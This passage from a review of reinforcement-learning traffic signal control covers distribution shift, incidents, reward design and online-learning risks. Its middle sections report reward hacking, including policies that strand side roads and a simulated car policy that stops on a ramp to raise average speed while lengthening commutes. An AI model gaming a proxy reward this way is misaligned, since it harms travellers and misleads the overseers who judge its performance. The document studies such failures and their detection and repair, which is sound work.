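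They also ran a FRAP++ controller without adapting it to the new traffic. In the worst case, journeys took 245 seconds, 66 per cent longer than under the retrained controller. (The text and tables of the paper disagree about which traffic this controller had trained on, so the figure is only a rough guide.) This happened in one of the scenarios with 30 per cent more traffic, which is awkward for the way the team measured shift. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

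D = Σ P_train(i) log( P_train(i) / P_test(i) )

Here P(i) is the share of all vehicles that make movement i. The formula uses only shares, so the distance stays at zero when traffic on every movement grows by the same proportion.

Results were less consistent on recorded traffic from a junction in Orem, Utah. After training on the morning peak, MetaLight averaged 96 seconds in the evening peak, compared with 87 for the FRAP++ controller with adaptation. After training on midday traffic, MetaLight averaged 90 seconds and FRAP++ with adaptation 89, while a controller without adaptation did best, at 85. Differences of a few seconds in these tests probably mean little.

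MetaLight shortens the work of installing a controller at a new junction. This solves only part of the problem because, as Taschin and colleagues point out, traffic can also change after installation.

### Training on more than one pattern

A simpler remedy is to train on a wider range of traffic. Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, trained one controller on a single demand pattern, A, and another on three patterns, A, B and C. At a simulated junction with eight phases, the two controllers reduced average delay on pattern A by 11 to 32 per cent compared with actuated control, depending on the movement. The controller trained on three patterns needed about 1,250 simulated hours instead of 500 before its results levelled off, but it did about as well on pattern A as the one trained only on that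 pattern.

The team then tested traffic patterns that were new to both controllers. They rated the difference between patterns from 0 to 1 with an index from image comparison. Pattern E differs from A by only 0.216, and both controllers beat actuated control on most of its movements. Pattern D differs from A by 0.603, the largest difference in the set. The specialist caused more delay than actuated control on D's two eastbound movements, one of them the left turn. The broadly trained controller beat actuated control on most of D's movements and was slightly worse on two left turns with only 60 vehicles an hour each.

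The figure of 0.603 overstates how much pattern D differed from the broadly trained controller's training traffic, because D differs from pattern B by only 0.349. The result supports training on more varied traffic, but it does not show that a controller can handle traffic far from anything it was trained on. The tests also kept demand between about half of the junction's capacity and slightly above it. Kwesiga and colleagues chose this range because the methods behave alike outside it. In light traffic, minimum green times largely determine the signal timing, and in heavy overload, most phases run to their maximum.

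The researchers re-optimised the actuated controller's settings for every test pattern, which made it a demanding baseline for the learning controllers. The specialist performed worse than this retuned controller on the eastbound movements, but it might have done better against one still set for pattern A.

### Blocked lanes and closed roads

Incidents should be harder for a controller to handle than changes in demand, because a blocked lane alters how queues grow and clear as well as how many vehicles arrive. *Adaptive Coordination Offsets for Signalized Arterial Intersections using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a simulation of signals along a main road, gives some support for this. The controller had no training on disruptions, but it limited the growth in delay during midday surges in demand better than the baseline did. With lanes blocked, it still reduced delay overall, but its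 results varied more from run to run, and some were worse than the baseline's.

A blocked lane also affects junctions some distance away, because drivers look for other routes and queues grow back through the network. *How Well Do Reinforcement Learning Approaches Cope With Disruptions* (Korecki, Dailisan and Helbing, 2023) examines how several popular learning methods handle disruptions. *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (Nguyen, Azevedo and colleagues, 2025) introduces T-REX, a simulator that blocks lanes at random places and times. Its simulated drivers slow down near the incident, change lanes, and may reroute once they learn of it.

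No control method was best in every respect. Two kinds of controller learned quickly and did well in stable traffic but got much worse during incidents. In one, each junction learns its own Q-values independently. In the other, each junction works from the imbalance between vehicles on its incoming and outgoing lanes. Controllers with a higher level that coordinates the junctions tended to hold up better in large, irregular networks, but they took longer to train.

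Nguyen and colleagues also found that including incidents in the training did not improve performance during incidents unless the controller had an explicit way to recognise them. This fits the closed-road calculation, where training on both conditions only averages the two. However, two members of the team, Rodrigues and Azevedo, had reported in 2019 that such training did make a controller more resilient. That study covered a single junction, where the detectors may pick up most of what an incident changes. In a network, the cause can be several streets away, and local queues may look normal until the diverted traffic arrives.

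Controllers trained specifically for disruption can apparently do better. *Traffic Signal Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning Toward Enhanced Resilience* reports that, in a simulated network modelled on Sioux Falls, such a controller improved resilience by 23.8 to 69.2 per cent over conventional control under severe disruption. According to AlphaGalileo's *AI-enabled traffic signals help urban road networks recover faster from disruption*, the reward reflected the network's accumulated loss of performance, and severe disruption meant cutting the capacity of selected roads by 75 per cent. The model advances from day to day as travellers adjust their routes, so the result concerns recovery over many days more than the first half-hour after a crash. The study compared the controller with fixed-time control and two rules based on capacity and saturation, but not with actuated control.

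### Why the results disagree

The studies disagree partly because they tested different changes. Kwesiga and colleagues changed the traffic demand but kept the junction the same, whereas Nguyen and colleagues changed both the road and the drivers' behaviour. A controller that copes with a change in demand can still fail when the road and driver behaviour change. Broader training helps more with changes in demand.

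The baseline matters at least as much. *Deep Reinforcement Meta-Learning and Self-Organization in Complex Systems* (Korecki, 2023) compares learning controllers, including MetaLight, with a hand-written method in which each junction follows two rules. One rule keeps total waiting low, and the other serves any stream whose queue has passed a critical length. The tests used one case with traffic like the training traffic and four that differed from it by increasing amounts. On an irregular network from Atlanta, average travel times under the rules were about half those under the best learning controller in four of the five cases. On a regular grid from Hangzhou, the two were level.

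This is weaker evidence than it first appears that learning controllers cannot handle shift. In Atlanta the rules were already ahead on traffic like that used in training, so shift cannot explain the whole gap, and Korecki attributes it mainly to the irregular layout. The comparison also somewhat favoured the rules, because Korecki took the learning controllers' results from an earlier paper but chose the rules' waiting limits after trying five settings on the test traffic. With badly chosen limits, the rules failed too. At the greatest distance in Atlanta, average journeys took 1,114 seconds with the strictest setting, against 233 with the chosen one.

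In the same experiment, journeys in Atlanta took nearly three times as long at the greatest distance as on the original traffic, even with the chosen limits and with rules that had never been trained. The more distant scenarios had more vehicles, which entered the network sooner. Longer journeys after a shift in other studies may therefore simply reflect heavier traffic. To measure the effect of outdated training alone, researchers need to compare the controller with one trained on the new traffic, as Taschin and colleagues did.

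A city, however, wants to know whether its old learning controller now does worse than its old conventional one would have. Answering that requires testing both controllers on the new traffic with their old settings. Taschin and Tonguz ran these tests, but they analyzed how closely each controller's results follow the distance between the old and new traffic, not which controller gets vehicles through sooner.

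## Can a controller meet its stated goal and still make traffic worse?

A learning controller can also do badly on the same traffic it was trained on. Training favors policies that earn a high reward, and the reward is nearly always a proxy for what the city wants. Where the two differ, a policy can score very well while traffic gets worse, which researchers call reward hacking. Hand-written rules have a similar weakness, as the near misses under SCATS in Doha showed. Training makes the problem worse because it searches a vast number of policies and keeps whichever scores best, including ones no engineer would have thought to write.

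### Why travel time is seldom the reward

Drivers mostly care about how long a journey takes, but travel time is hard to use as the reward for a learning controller. The controller needs a score every few seconds, and a vehicle's travel time is not known until it arrives. By then the signals have changed many times, and it is hard to work out which decisions helped. Cities also seldom measure travel time, since ordinary loop detectors can detect vehicles but not identify them. Zheng, Zang and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnosing Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, add that travel time depends partly on things the signals do not control, such as how fast a driver would go on an empty road.

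Designers therefore use substitutes, each of which leaves something out:

- **Queue length** is the number of vehicles standing on the approaches. It leaves out vehicles that crawl, vehicles queuing beyond the last detector, and how long anyone has waited.
- **Waiting time** adds up the seconds that vehicles stand still. It requires sensors that can follow individual vehicles, and a total or average can hide one very long wait.
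- **Average speed** covers the vehicles near the junction. A stationary vehicle lowers it equally whether it has stood there for ten seconds or ten minutes.
- **Throughput** is the number of vehicles that have crossed since the last decision. Vehicles that never cross do not appear in it at all.
- **Pressure** is the difference in traffic density between incoming and outgoing lanes, as *Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity* (2026) defines it. It needs detectors downstream, and a junction with equally full roads on both sides scores the same as an empty one.

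None of these counts pedestrians unless the designer adds them. *Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity* describes two designs that do. One includes pedestrian waiting among six weighted factors, and the other counts delayed travellers, whether on foot, in private vehicles or on public transport.

Queue length has the best theoretical case. Zheng and colleagues prove that, in a simplified system, minimising it also minimises average travel time:

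T = τ q / N + l / μ

Here T is the average travel time of N vehicles, τ the time from the first arrival to the last departure, q the average total queue, l the length of the road and μ the speed on an empty road. A vehicle that stands for one second adds one to the queue during that second and one second to its own travel time, so the queue summed over time equals the total waiting time. If 100 vehicles pass in 600 seconds and the queue averages five, they wait 3,000 vehicle-seconds altogether, or an average of 30 seconds each. The proof covers only average travel time, sets the discount factor to 1 and assumes that the controller observes the whole queue.

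Many designers combine several measures instead. Zheng and colleagues found that small changes in the weights could produce very different results, and that there was no principled way to choose them. *Adaptive traffic signal control optimization using a novel road partition* (2026) uses a reward that gives waiting a weight of −0.7, speed 0.2 and fuel −0.1, but the waiting penalty stops growing at 200 seconds, so longer waits add nothing to it. The paper also scales speed and fuel differently in its text and in its formula. Speed counts a third more under the text's scaling than under the formula's, and fuel counts twice as much.

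### A side road that never gets green

Suppose the north–south road can pass one vehicle per second on green, and vehicles arrive at that same rate. Three vehicles are waiting on the east–west road, which can pass one every two seconds, and no more arrive there. Each phase change loses four seconds, and the controller decides every ten seconds whether to make one.

With throughput as the reward, keeping the north–south green earns 10 at every step. Switching to the side road earns 3, because only six seconds of green remain after the change. Switching back earns 6, and then the reward returns to 10. Serving the side road therefore earns 11 less than staying on the main road, and no later reward makes up the difference. The loss is the same whether the side road has waited ten seconds or an hour, because the reward does not include waiting time. The best policy under this reward leaves the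 three vehicles there for as long as the main road stays busy.

Now suppose the reward is minus the total time that the queuing vehicles have waited so far. The penalty for the three vehicles is 30 after ten seconds, 60 after twenty and 90 after thirty. Serving them would hold up the main road for 14 seconds and leave a queue of 14 vehicles there, with waits spread between 0 and 14 seconds, for a penalty of about 100. After about 35 seconds, the penalty for the three vehicles exceeds that and keeps rising, so leaving them there indefinitely cannot be the best policy.

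This result depends on the reward counting accumulated waiting. If it counts only the waiting added since the last decision, the three vehicles count for 30 at every step however long they have been there, against 140 for the queue of 14. A controller rewarded for short queues compares 3 with 14 and also strands the side road. Minimizing average travel time would do the same, since a standing queue of 14 adds more to the total than three stranded vehicles do. In these cases the goal is at fault as much as the proxy, because a city that asks only for the lowest average sets no limit on how long anyone waits.

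A controller rewarded for short queues would give the side road a green once the main road had long enough gaps. One rewarded for throughput may not, because of the discount factor. If nine vehicles arrive per step instead of ten, switching to the side road earns 3, then 6, then 10 per step for twelve steps while the backlog clears. Over the same period, that is 3 more than holding the main road's green would earn. But with a discount factor of 0.9, the early losses outweigh the later gains, and switching is worth about 2.9 less than holding. A hard limit on waiting time would end the starvation under any of these rewards.

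Milder versions occur in simulation. *Traffic Co-Simulation Framework Empowered by Infrastructure Camera Sensing and Reinforcement Learning* (Azfar, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2019 experiment in which a learning controller reduced delay compared with actuated control but increased it for left turns.

### Which rewards worked at a simulated junction

*Assessment of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning Traffic Signal Control* (Cabrejas Egea, Howell and colleagues, 2020) is an early systematic comparison of rewards. The team modelled a four-arm junction in Greater Manchester, calibrated the model with three and a half months of data, and gave the controller only the inputs that the sensors there could supply. The simulated signals also kept to real minimum greens and changeover times. The team trained ten controllers for each reward and reported the best. The table gives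 average waiting times in seconds at three levels of demand, and the middle level is roughly the observed peak.

| Reward | 1,714 vehicles/h | 2,117 vehicles/h | 2,400 vehicles/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed, scaled by demand | 6.1 | 8.2 | 14.3 |
| Queue length | 6.6 | 9.0 | 16.2 |
| Waiting time | 6.6 | 11.9 | 26.3 |
| Change in waiting time | 7.2 | 16.6 | 29.2 |
| Throughput | 28.0 | 51.2 | 55.7 |
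| *Actuated control, for comparison* | 8.7 | 14.8 | 27.9 |

Throughput was by far the worst. The side road example suggests one possible reason, and the timing of decisions may be another. A decision to extend a green covered 0.6 seconds, while a decision to switch covered the whole changeover and the minimum green after it. The controller could therefore get credit for more crossings from one switch than from one extension, which may have taught it to switch too often.

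The result for waiting time is more surprising. The team measured waiting time at the end, yet controllers trained on it did worse than those trained on speed, and in heavy traffic they barely beat actuated control. A reward can therefore be closer to the goal and still be harder to learn from. Cabrejas Egea and colleagues suggest that speeds and queues describe a single moment, which suits the mathematics of reinforcement learning, while waiting time carries over from earlier moments. They also point out that speed measurements include crawling vehicles, which queues and waiting time miss.

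The comparison leaves out pedestrians: the team removed the junction's pedestrian stage from the controller's choices and left it for later work. Three of the four authors were at Vivacity Labs, which supplied the sensors. The team also writes that the research "has since been deployed to manage real traffic", but doesn't describe the deployment. If that is right, a learning controller was in service before Chen and colleagues wrote in 2022 that they knew of none.

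Azfar and colleagues later tested four rewards with more realistic sensing. They placed virtual cameras on the signal poles of a simulated 3D town and had an image-recognition program count the vehicles. Although the program made errors, the controllers improved traffic flow significantly compared with fixed-time or actuated control, and more accurate detection improved it further.

### The vehicle that stopped on the ramp

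*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) simulates a motorway with an on-ramp. The policy sets the acceleration of a few self-driving cars rather than controlling signals. Each of these cars observes its own position and speed and those of the cars directly in front and behind. The other vehicles follow a standard model of human driving. The true goal is a short average commute with little harsh acceleration. The proxy goal replaces commute time with the average speed of all vehicles.

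A controller can raise average speed and still lengthen the average commute, even though higher speeds and shorter commutes seem like the same goal. Small neural networks learned to merge their cars onto the motorway, which slightly slowed the traffic there. Larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged. This raised average speed because the many vehicles on the motorway no longer had to make room, but it lengthened the average commute because the people on the ramp were stuck.

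For example, suppose 20 vehicles would travel at 25 metres per second undisturbed, and one merging car slows everyone, itself included, to 23. If the car stops on the ramp instead, the average speed of all 21 vehicles is higher, at 20 × 25 / 21, or about 23.8. The stopped car adds a single zero to that average, however long it waits.

When the networks reached a certain size, the proxy reward rose sharply and the true reward fell. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition (a term from physics, unrelated to signal phases) and warn that extrapolating from smaller networks would not have predicted it. In the traffic simulations, finer control over acceleration also lowered the true reward while the proxy stayed about the same. But of the four flawed proxies they tried in traffic, the one that merely gave acceleration too little weight caused no such drop.

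They then tested whether a program could spot the problematic policies without access to the true reward. Each detector compared a policy's actions with those of a small network that people had checked and trusted, and gave a higher score the more they differed. For the speed proxy, seven of the 23 policies were problematic, which gave only 112 pairs of one problematic and one acceptable policy. A detector ranked a pair correctly if it gave the problematic policy the higher score, and guessing would get 50 per cent right. Two detectors based on the average difference ranked 59 and 62 pairs correctly (52.7 and 55.4 per cent). A third, which used the range of differences during a run, ranked 80 correctly (71.4 per cent). On another traffic task, a motorway bottleneck, two detectors reached 88.9 per cent, but every detector fell below 60 per cent on at least one of the five tasks.

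Average speed worked in Manchester but failed here. One difference is that Manchester's side roads carried substantial traffic, so stopping them would have lowered the average, whereas the ramp held few cars. Selecting the best of ten runs probably helped too. Cabrejas Egea and colleagues chose it by waiting time, so they would have discarded a run that had learned to strand a whole road. They might still have missed a few stranded vehicles, because the results are averages.

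### Later work on the merge simulation

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, explain the failure by asking where the proxy was reliable in the first place. When people drive normally, higher average speed does go with shorter commutes. People almost never stop indefinitely on a ramp, so nobody choosing the proxy would have considered that case, and this is where the link breaks. Their remedy rewards a policy for a high proxy score but penalises it for entering situations that are rare under a base policy, in this case a model of human driving:

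maximise J(π, proxy) − λ √ χ²( μ_π ‖ μ_base )

J is the average proxy reward under policy π, and μ is how often a policy reaches each combination of state and action. χ² measures how much these frequencies differ between the new policy and human drivers, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the new policy spends 10 per cent of its time stopped on the ramp and human drivers spend 0.1 per cent, the ratio is 100 and this situation alone adds about 10 to χ².

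Human-like driving scored −2.28 on the true goal (in thousands, where nearer zero is better). The policy trained on speed alone scored −57.38, about 25 times worse. Adding the best form of the penalty improved the score to −1.15. That is better than human-like driving, and about five sixths of the way from its score to the −0.93 reached by a policy trained directly on the true goal. These are medians of five runs, and results for one variant of the penalty varied so much that at least one run must have gone badly wrong.

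Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) point out in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* that Laidlaw and colleagues chose the value of λ that gave the best true reward, which a designer who knows only the proxy cannot do. Liu and colleagues instead train against the worst true goal that is still correlated with the proxy to a given degree, and choose their settings by that worst case. They report better worst-case results than the earlier method on the merge task and competitive results on the actual true goal.

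*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes a way to correct the reward itself. The program shows a person pairs of runs, usually one from the policy trained on the proxy and one from a safe reference policy, and learns a correction from the person's preferences. On a set of tasks that includes the merge, this needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. The experiments used a statistical model of human choice in place of people, so real traffic engineers might give less consistent answers.

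At a junction, the existing actuated control could serve as the reference policy. That control would rarely hold a side road at red for ten minutes, just as human drivers rarely park on a ramp. A similar penalty should therefore discourage such long reds, though the merge experiments do not test this.

### When the flaw appears only in service

The ramp policy was already bad when training ended, and anyone who measured commute times would have caught it. A flaw like this goes undetected when the tests leave out the same things as the proxy. For example, if a designer trains a controller on throughput and then tests it on throughput, neither measurement includes the stranded vehicles.

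Tests that measure the right thing can still miss the traffic conditions in which proxy and goal diverge. In the side road example, the three vehicles get their green if the main road is quiet enough, so a trial in light traffic would miss the fault, which would appear at the first busy peak. Averaging results across conditions can also hide such a fault. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) removes the waiting and queue terms from a reward one at a time and tests each version at normal demand and at 15 per cent above and below it. It then pools the three sets of results, which would dilute a fault that appears only at the highest demand.

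An upgrade can also expose a flaw that was harmless before. If the operator installs a larger network but keeps the same reward, the merge results suggest that behaviour could change abruptly, so the old test results would no longer apply. Pan and colleagues note that once a traffic controller is in service, the true reward may be observed only occasionally or never. A city that records queues but not pedestrians' waiting times could run a flawed controller for years without finding out.

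A frozen, well-tested policy is less likely to cause late surprises because its rule cannot change. If it serves the side road in a realistic test, it will do so on the street in the same traffic. The merge experiment supports this approach, since the true reward in the simulator was enough to identify the bad policies before they were used on any road. But the tests have to include saturated peaks and record the longest wait on each approach, for pedestrians as well as vehicles. They also have to cover the traffic that the junction will have in later years, because a frozen policy can have a flaw that goes unnoticed until demand grows enough to expose it. Testing before deployment is not enough with online learning, since the controller can find a new way to exploit its reward after the tests are over.

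## Can continued learning itself make a controller worse?

Online learning can damage a controller even if its reward matches what the city wants and its detectors work. The controller has to try inferior actions to find better ones, and what it learns this month can overwrite what it learned last winter. Its network may gradually stop learning. If neighbouring junctions are also learning, their changing behaviour can keep making its policy out of date, and its training data may reflect its own past decisions more than the traffic. Researchers have observed some of these problems in simulated traffic and others only in unrelated tasks.

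### Why let a controller keep learning

The argument for online learning is that traffic keeps changing. A frozen policy cannot adapt to the changes, so its results can get worse over time, as a fixed timing plan's do.

Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2020), in *Quantifying the Impact of Non-Stationarity in Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control*, simulated a grid of 16 junctions, each with its own Q-table. Every 20,000 steps, or about 28 hours at five seconds a step, the traffic switched between two patterns. In the first, a vehicle entered every three seconds on each of eight routes. In the second, a vehicle entered every two seconds on each of the four west–east routes and every six seconds on each of the four north–south routes. Total traffic was the same in both. When the team switched off learning as the pattern changed, waiting times rose.

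In the same study, giving the signals less information, for example by leaving out the density of traffic on each approach, harmed performance more than the changes in traffic did. A city with an ageing policy might therefore gain more from better detectors than from letting the policy learn.

### Trial actions on real traffic

A learner can't find out that an action has become better without taking it, so it usually chooses a random action with some small probability and the best-known action otherwise. In *Unified Optimization of Traffic Signal and Lane Channelization for an Isolated Intersection* (2026), a simulated signal controller made a decision every 20 seconds for 500 hours, while the share of random decisions fell from 100 to 10 per cent. On a street, that would take about three weeks of continuous operation. Even at the final rate, the controller would make about 18 random decisions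 an hour.

The delay a trial causes depends heavily on how busy the junction is. At the earlier junction, the main road can pass one vehicle per second. If a trial there gives one ten-second step to an empty side road, the main road loses 14 seconds of green, including the four seconds lost in switching back. If vehicles arrive on the main road at half the rate it can pass, a queue of seven vehicles forms and clears in another 14 seconds, and the total delay is 98 vehicle-seconds. If they arrive at nine tenths of that rate, the queue reaches about 13 vehicles and takes over two minutes to clear. The total delay is then 882 vehicle-seconds, nine times as much.

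An operator could confine trials to quiet hours, when they disrupt less traffic, but the controller would then learn little about the peak, when good decisions matter most. The operator also cannot easily plan how many trials to allow. In *Towards sustainable traffic control*, Miletić, Koltovska Nechoska and colleagues (2025) note that the number of learning steps a controller needs is usually unknown beforehand.

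Training in a simulator first avoids the worst of this. *SIGMA* (2026), for example, describes a signal controller that trains on synthetic traffic and then refines its policy in operation. But Wang, White and White (2025) found in *Fine-Tuning without Performance Degradation* that many methods for continuing to train an already trained policy either made it worse at first or improved it very slowly. They address this by increasing exploration only when the learner's measured performance is good enough. Their experiments did not involve traffic, where an early drop in performance would delay travellers.

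Harm from exploration is the best established of these problems in traffic, at least in simulation. In *Using a Deep Reinforcement Learning Agent for Traffic Signal Control* (2016), the agent, an early example of such a controller, took mostly random actions at the start of training. Its rewards, which measured changes in delay, swung more and more widely as a run went on. The effects of bad trials can evidently build up when the queues from one have not cleared before the next.

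### Forgetting rare conditions

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier knowledge when a model learns something new. It happens even in a simple Q-table. In the earlier example, a road closure changed the value of keeping the north–south green from −54 to −81.5. Suppose an online learner has learned the new value and the road then reopens. With a learning rate of 0.1, each visit to that state moves the estimate a tenth of the remaining way back to −54, so ten visits erase about 65 per cent of the correction. This is right for the open road, but the controller has to relearn the closure value when the road next closes. Alegre and colleagues warn that signals may go through a "constant process of forgetting and relearning" and perform below their best for long periods.

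A neural network can also forget how to handle conditions it has not encountered recently, because it uses the same weights for all traffic situations. During months of ordinary weekdays, training keeps adjusting those weights without any snow data to correct the network's response to snow.

The clearest measurements of this come from tasks other than traffic control. *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes programs that learned four parking manoeuvres in sequence, with 500,000 training steps each. When training moved from perpendicular to diagonal parking, two methods, PPO and Drama, lost much of their skill at perpendicular parking. A third, SAC, kept that skill as long as its replay buffer, a store of past experiences it keeps training on, still held enough examples of perpendicular parking.

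That condition is hard to meet at a junction. The controller in *Unified Optimization of Traffic Signal and Lane Channelization for an Isolated Intersection* stores 20,000 experiences, which at one decision every 20 seconds is less than five days of traffic. If such a controller ran continuously and discarded its oldest experiences first, by Saturday it would have none left from the previous Sunday. A larger store would help, but some designs discard rare conditions deliberately. In *Efficient Replay Memory Architectures in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Congestion Control*, Chodhary, Octavian and Han (2024) save space by keeping frequent, high-reward situations and filtering out rare ones. This improved throughput in simulation, but average throughput would hardly change if the controller responded worse to one snowy morning a year.

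Other remedies work only partly. Elastic weight consolidation limits changes to the weights that matter most for earlier tasks. *Continual Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) found in experiments that it reduced forgetting but did not prevent it, and that adjusting its settings made little difference. *Complementary Learning System Empowers Online Continual Learning of Vehicle Motion Forecasting* (2025) reports that when programs learned to predict how vehicles will move, every method tested got worse at earlier tasks as it learned new ones, although those designed to retain old knowledge lost less.

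It is also hard to say how much a signal controller would forget when it adapts from normal evening traffic to football-match traffic. According to *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers have yet to quantify how forgetting depends on how similar the tasks are.

An alternative is to keep a separate policy for each kind of traffic, so that training one does not change the others. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) take a similar approach by reusing stored policies, and their simulated signals adapted to new conditions much faster than signals that learned from scratch. With separate policies, the controller must identify the current kind of traffic. *Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (2019) combines Q-learning with a test for changes in the traffic. In its experiment, traffic volumes at one junction changed halfway through a run of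 a million simulated seconds, and the method detected the change and learned a policy for the new volumes. A single lasting change is much easier to recognise than the mixture of weather, roadworks and events on a real street.

In *Towards Adaptive Traffic Pattern Clustering Reinforcement Learning in Traffic Signal Control*, Klein and Redeker propose a version that groups recent traffic into patterns as it runs and trains one controller per pattern in a simulator. They have not yet tested it. When the number of patterns reaches a limit, the system merges the two most similar and keeps the controller that covers more traffic. A rare pattern that resembles a common one could lose its own controller, which would bring back the original problem.

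### Losing the ability to learn

A neural network that has learned for a long time can become worse at learning anything new, a problem researchers call loss of plasticity. Dohare and colleagues published the best-known demonstration in *Nature* in 2024. An earlier version of that work, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), trained networks on thousands of image-recognition tasks in succession and found the loss can be severe.

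Continued training can reduce a network's ability to learn by leaving more and more of its units stuck at zero. Many networks consist of units that output zero whenever their input is negative. If training pushes a unit's input below zero for every situation the network meets, the unit always outputs zero, and further training no longer changes its incoming weights.

*Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found the same problem in DQN, the standard form of Q-learning with a neural network, when it played a changing series of Atari games. Replacing the network's units with a type that responds to both positive and negative inputs reduced the loss of plasticity but did not stop the network from forgetting. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) gives evidence that purely linear networks keep their ability to learn, but they can represent only linear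 relationships. This is a serious restriction for traffic, because one more vehicle has little effect until the queue is long enough to block the junction behind it.

All these results come from images and games. Whether they apply to traffic depends partly on what counts as a new task. If the morning peak, midday, evening peak and night each count as one, a junction goes through 1,460 in a year, which is on the scale of the image experiments. But the same four patterns repeat every day, so traffic may harm the network much less than a long series of unfamiliar tasks would.

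If a signal controller lost its plasticity, it would increasingly behave like a frozen policy, but one that nobody had chosen or tested, and the operator would still believe it was adapting.

### Neighbours that learn at the same time

Neighbouring signals control when platoons of vehicles reach a junction, so their policies affect the transition probabilities that the junction's Q-values depend on. When a neighbouring controller learns, those probabilities change, even if the city's traffic does not. Alegre and colleagues point out that the usual guarantee that Q-learning settles on the best policy no longer holds, because the best policy for each junction shifts as the others learn.

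Suppose platoons from junction A reach junction B ten seconds before B's green, and both controllers earn more reward when platoons pass without stopping. B learns to start its green ten seconds earlier, while A learns to release its platoons ten seconds later. Either change alone would have fixed the timing, but together they make the platoons arrive ten seconds after B's green begins. If both controllers then correct this error in full, they return to their original timings, and the cycle repeats.

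In this example, smaller corrections solve the problem. If each controller corrects a share c of the error, the error after one round is (1 − 2c) times what it was. With c = 1 the error changes sign but stays the same size, with c = 0.5 it disappears after one round, and with c = 0.1 it shrinks by a fifth each round. Letting one junction learn while the other stays fixed also works. The problem is harder in real networks because a junction has several neighbours and the controllers lack information about which of them caused an error.

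The problem is well known in theory. *Independent Reinforcement Learning for Weakly Cooperative Multiagent Traffic Control Problem* (2021) states that it often leads to junctions that fail to cooperate or to training that never settles. But poor performance in a network of learners does not show that they disrupted one another's learning. In the grid of 16 junctions, for instance, all the signals learned at once while the traffic changed, so the results do not separate the two effects. A cleaner experiment would hold demand constant and compare signals that learn together with signals that take turns learning.

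### Departures are not demand

A detector at the stop line counts vehicles that leave. When a queue remains at the end of the green, that count reflects how much green the controller gave and is a poor measure of how many drivers wanted to cross. Statisticians call such data censored because any demand above a limit goes unrecorded.

The following example is constructed. A junction has a northern approach, where 20 vehicles arrive per minute, and an eastern approach, where 14 arrive. Each has a saturation flow of 30 a minute, and phase changes lose no time. At each update, the controller sets the green splits in proportion to the vehicles it has just counted leaving:

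northern share = northern departures / (northern departures + eastern departures)

With an even split, each approach can pass 15 vehicles a minute. The northern approach passes 15 of its 20 vehicles, and the eastern approach passes all 14 of its vehicles. The new northern share is 15/29, or 51.7 per cent, which allows 15.5 vehicles a minute. If the split is 70:30, the northern approach can pass 21 vehicles a minute and the eastern approach 9, so 20 leave from the north and 9 from the east. The table shows how many vehicles leave per minute as the updates continue.

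| | From 50:50, north and east | From 70:30, north and east |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 15.0 and 14.0 | 20.0 and 9.0 |
| After 1 update | 15.5 and 14.0 | 20.0 and 9.3 |
| After 2 updates | 15.8 and 14.0 | 20.0 and 9.5 |
| After 3 updates | 15.9 and 14.0 | 20.0 and 9.7 |
| In the long run | 16 and 14 | 20 and 10 |

If the controller starts from an even split, the northern queue ends up growing by 4 vehicles a minute. If it starts from 70:30, the eastern queue does. The traffic is identical in both cases, so the starting split alone determines which queue keeps growing, and that split may just be left over from an earlier hour. If the controller starts at 60:40, it stays there, because the counts are then 18 and 12, the same ratio as the split that produced them. Both queues then grow by 2 vehicles a minute.

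More data of the same kind would not help. *Information Limits of Multistage Inventory Control* (2026) contains a proof of this for the equivalent problem in a shop, where sales can never exceed the stock. The sales records are identical whether demand always equals the stock or is always well above it, so no method can distinguish the two cases, however long the records run. Likewise, at an even split, 15 vehicles a minute leave the northern approach whether 15 or 20 arrive.

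A shop can even make its own data worse. If it runs out of stock, its sales figures understate demand, so it forecasts too little demand and orders less. *Censored Data Forecasting* (2024) describes this as a spiral-down effect and adds that a real inventory manager would step in. A signal controller that updates itself every few minutes may have nobody watching closely enough to intervene.

Counting arrivals upstream removes the error. With counts of 20 and 14 vehicles a minute, the controller gives the northern approach 59 per cent of the green from any starting point. About 17.6 and 12.4 vehicles leave each minute, so the queues grow by 2.4 and 1.6. The junction is still overloaded, since 34 vehicles arrive each minute and only 30 can leave, but the controller now divides the shortage in proportion to demand. *Spatial Supply Repositioning with Censored Demand Data* (2025) reports a similar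 result for moving shared vehicles around a city, where learning becomes considerably easier once the uncensored demand is available.

Upstream detectors also undercount demand when a queue grows back over them. Gurugram's short-range cameras have a similar limitation. But unlike a shop's disappointed customers, who leave no trace, most drivers who miss a green stay in the queue, so a controller that can measure the whole queue can recover the missing demand.

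The trap in the example also requires overload. If 18 and 10 vehicles arrived instead, both starting points would lead to splits that serve everyone, because the approach with spare green would lose some at each update. A trial in moderate traffic would therefore not reveal the problem. The evidence here is arithmetic and proofs from other fields, and measuring the effect on a street would require both upstream and stop-line counts.

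### Online learning or periodic retraining

Few cities seem to face this choice in its pure form yet. According to Klein and Redeker, the first learning controllers on real streets typically use pre-trained policies, with occasional offline updates or, at most, periodic fine-tuning in service.

Periodic retraining avoids several of the problems. The trial actions happen in a simulator, and engineers can include data from last winter's snow in every round of training. They can start each round from fresh weights, so plasticity has no time to decline, and train neighbouring junctions together before installing any of them. But retraining does not fix the error caused by censored data. If the operator retrains a policy each month on departures alone, the new policy will have the same error, and testing it on demand estimated from those departures would not reveal it.

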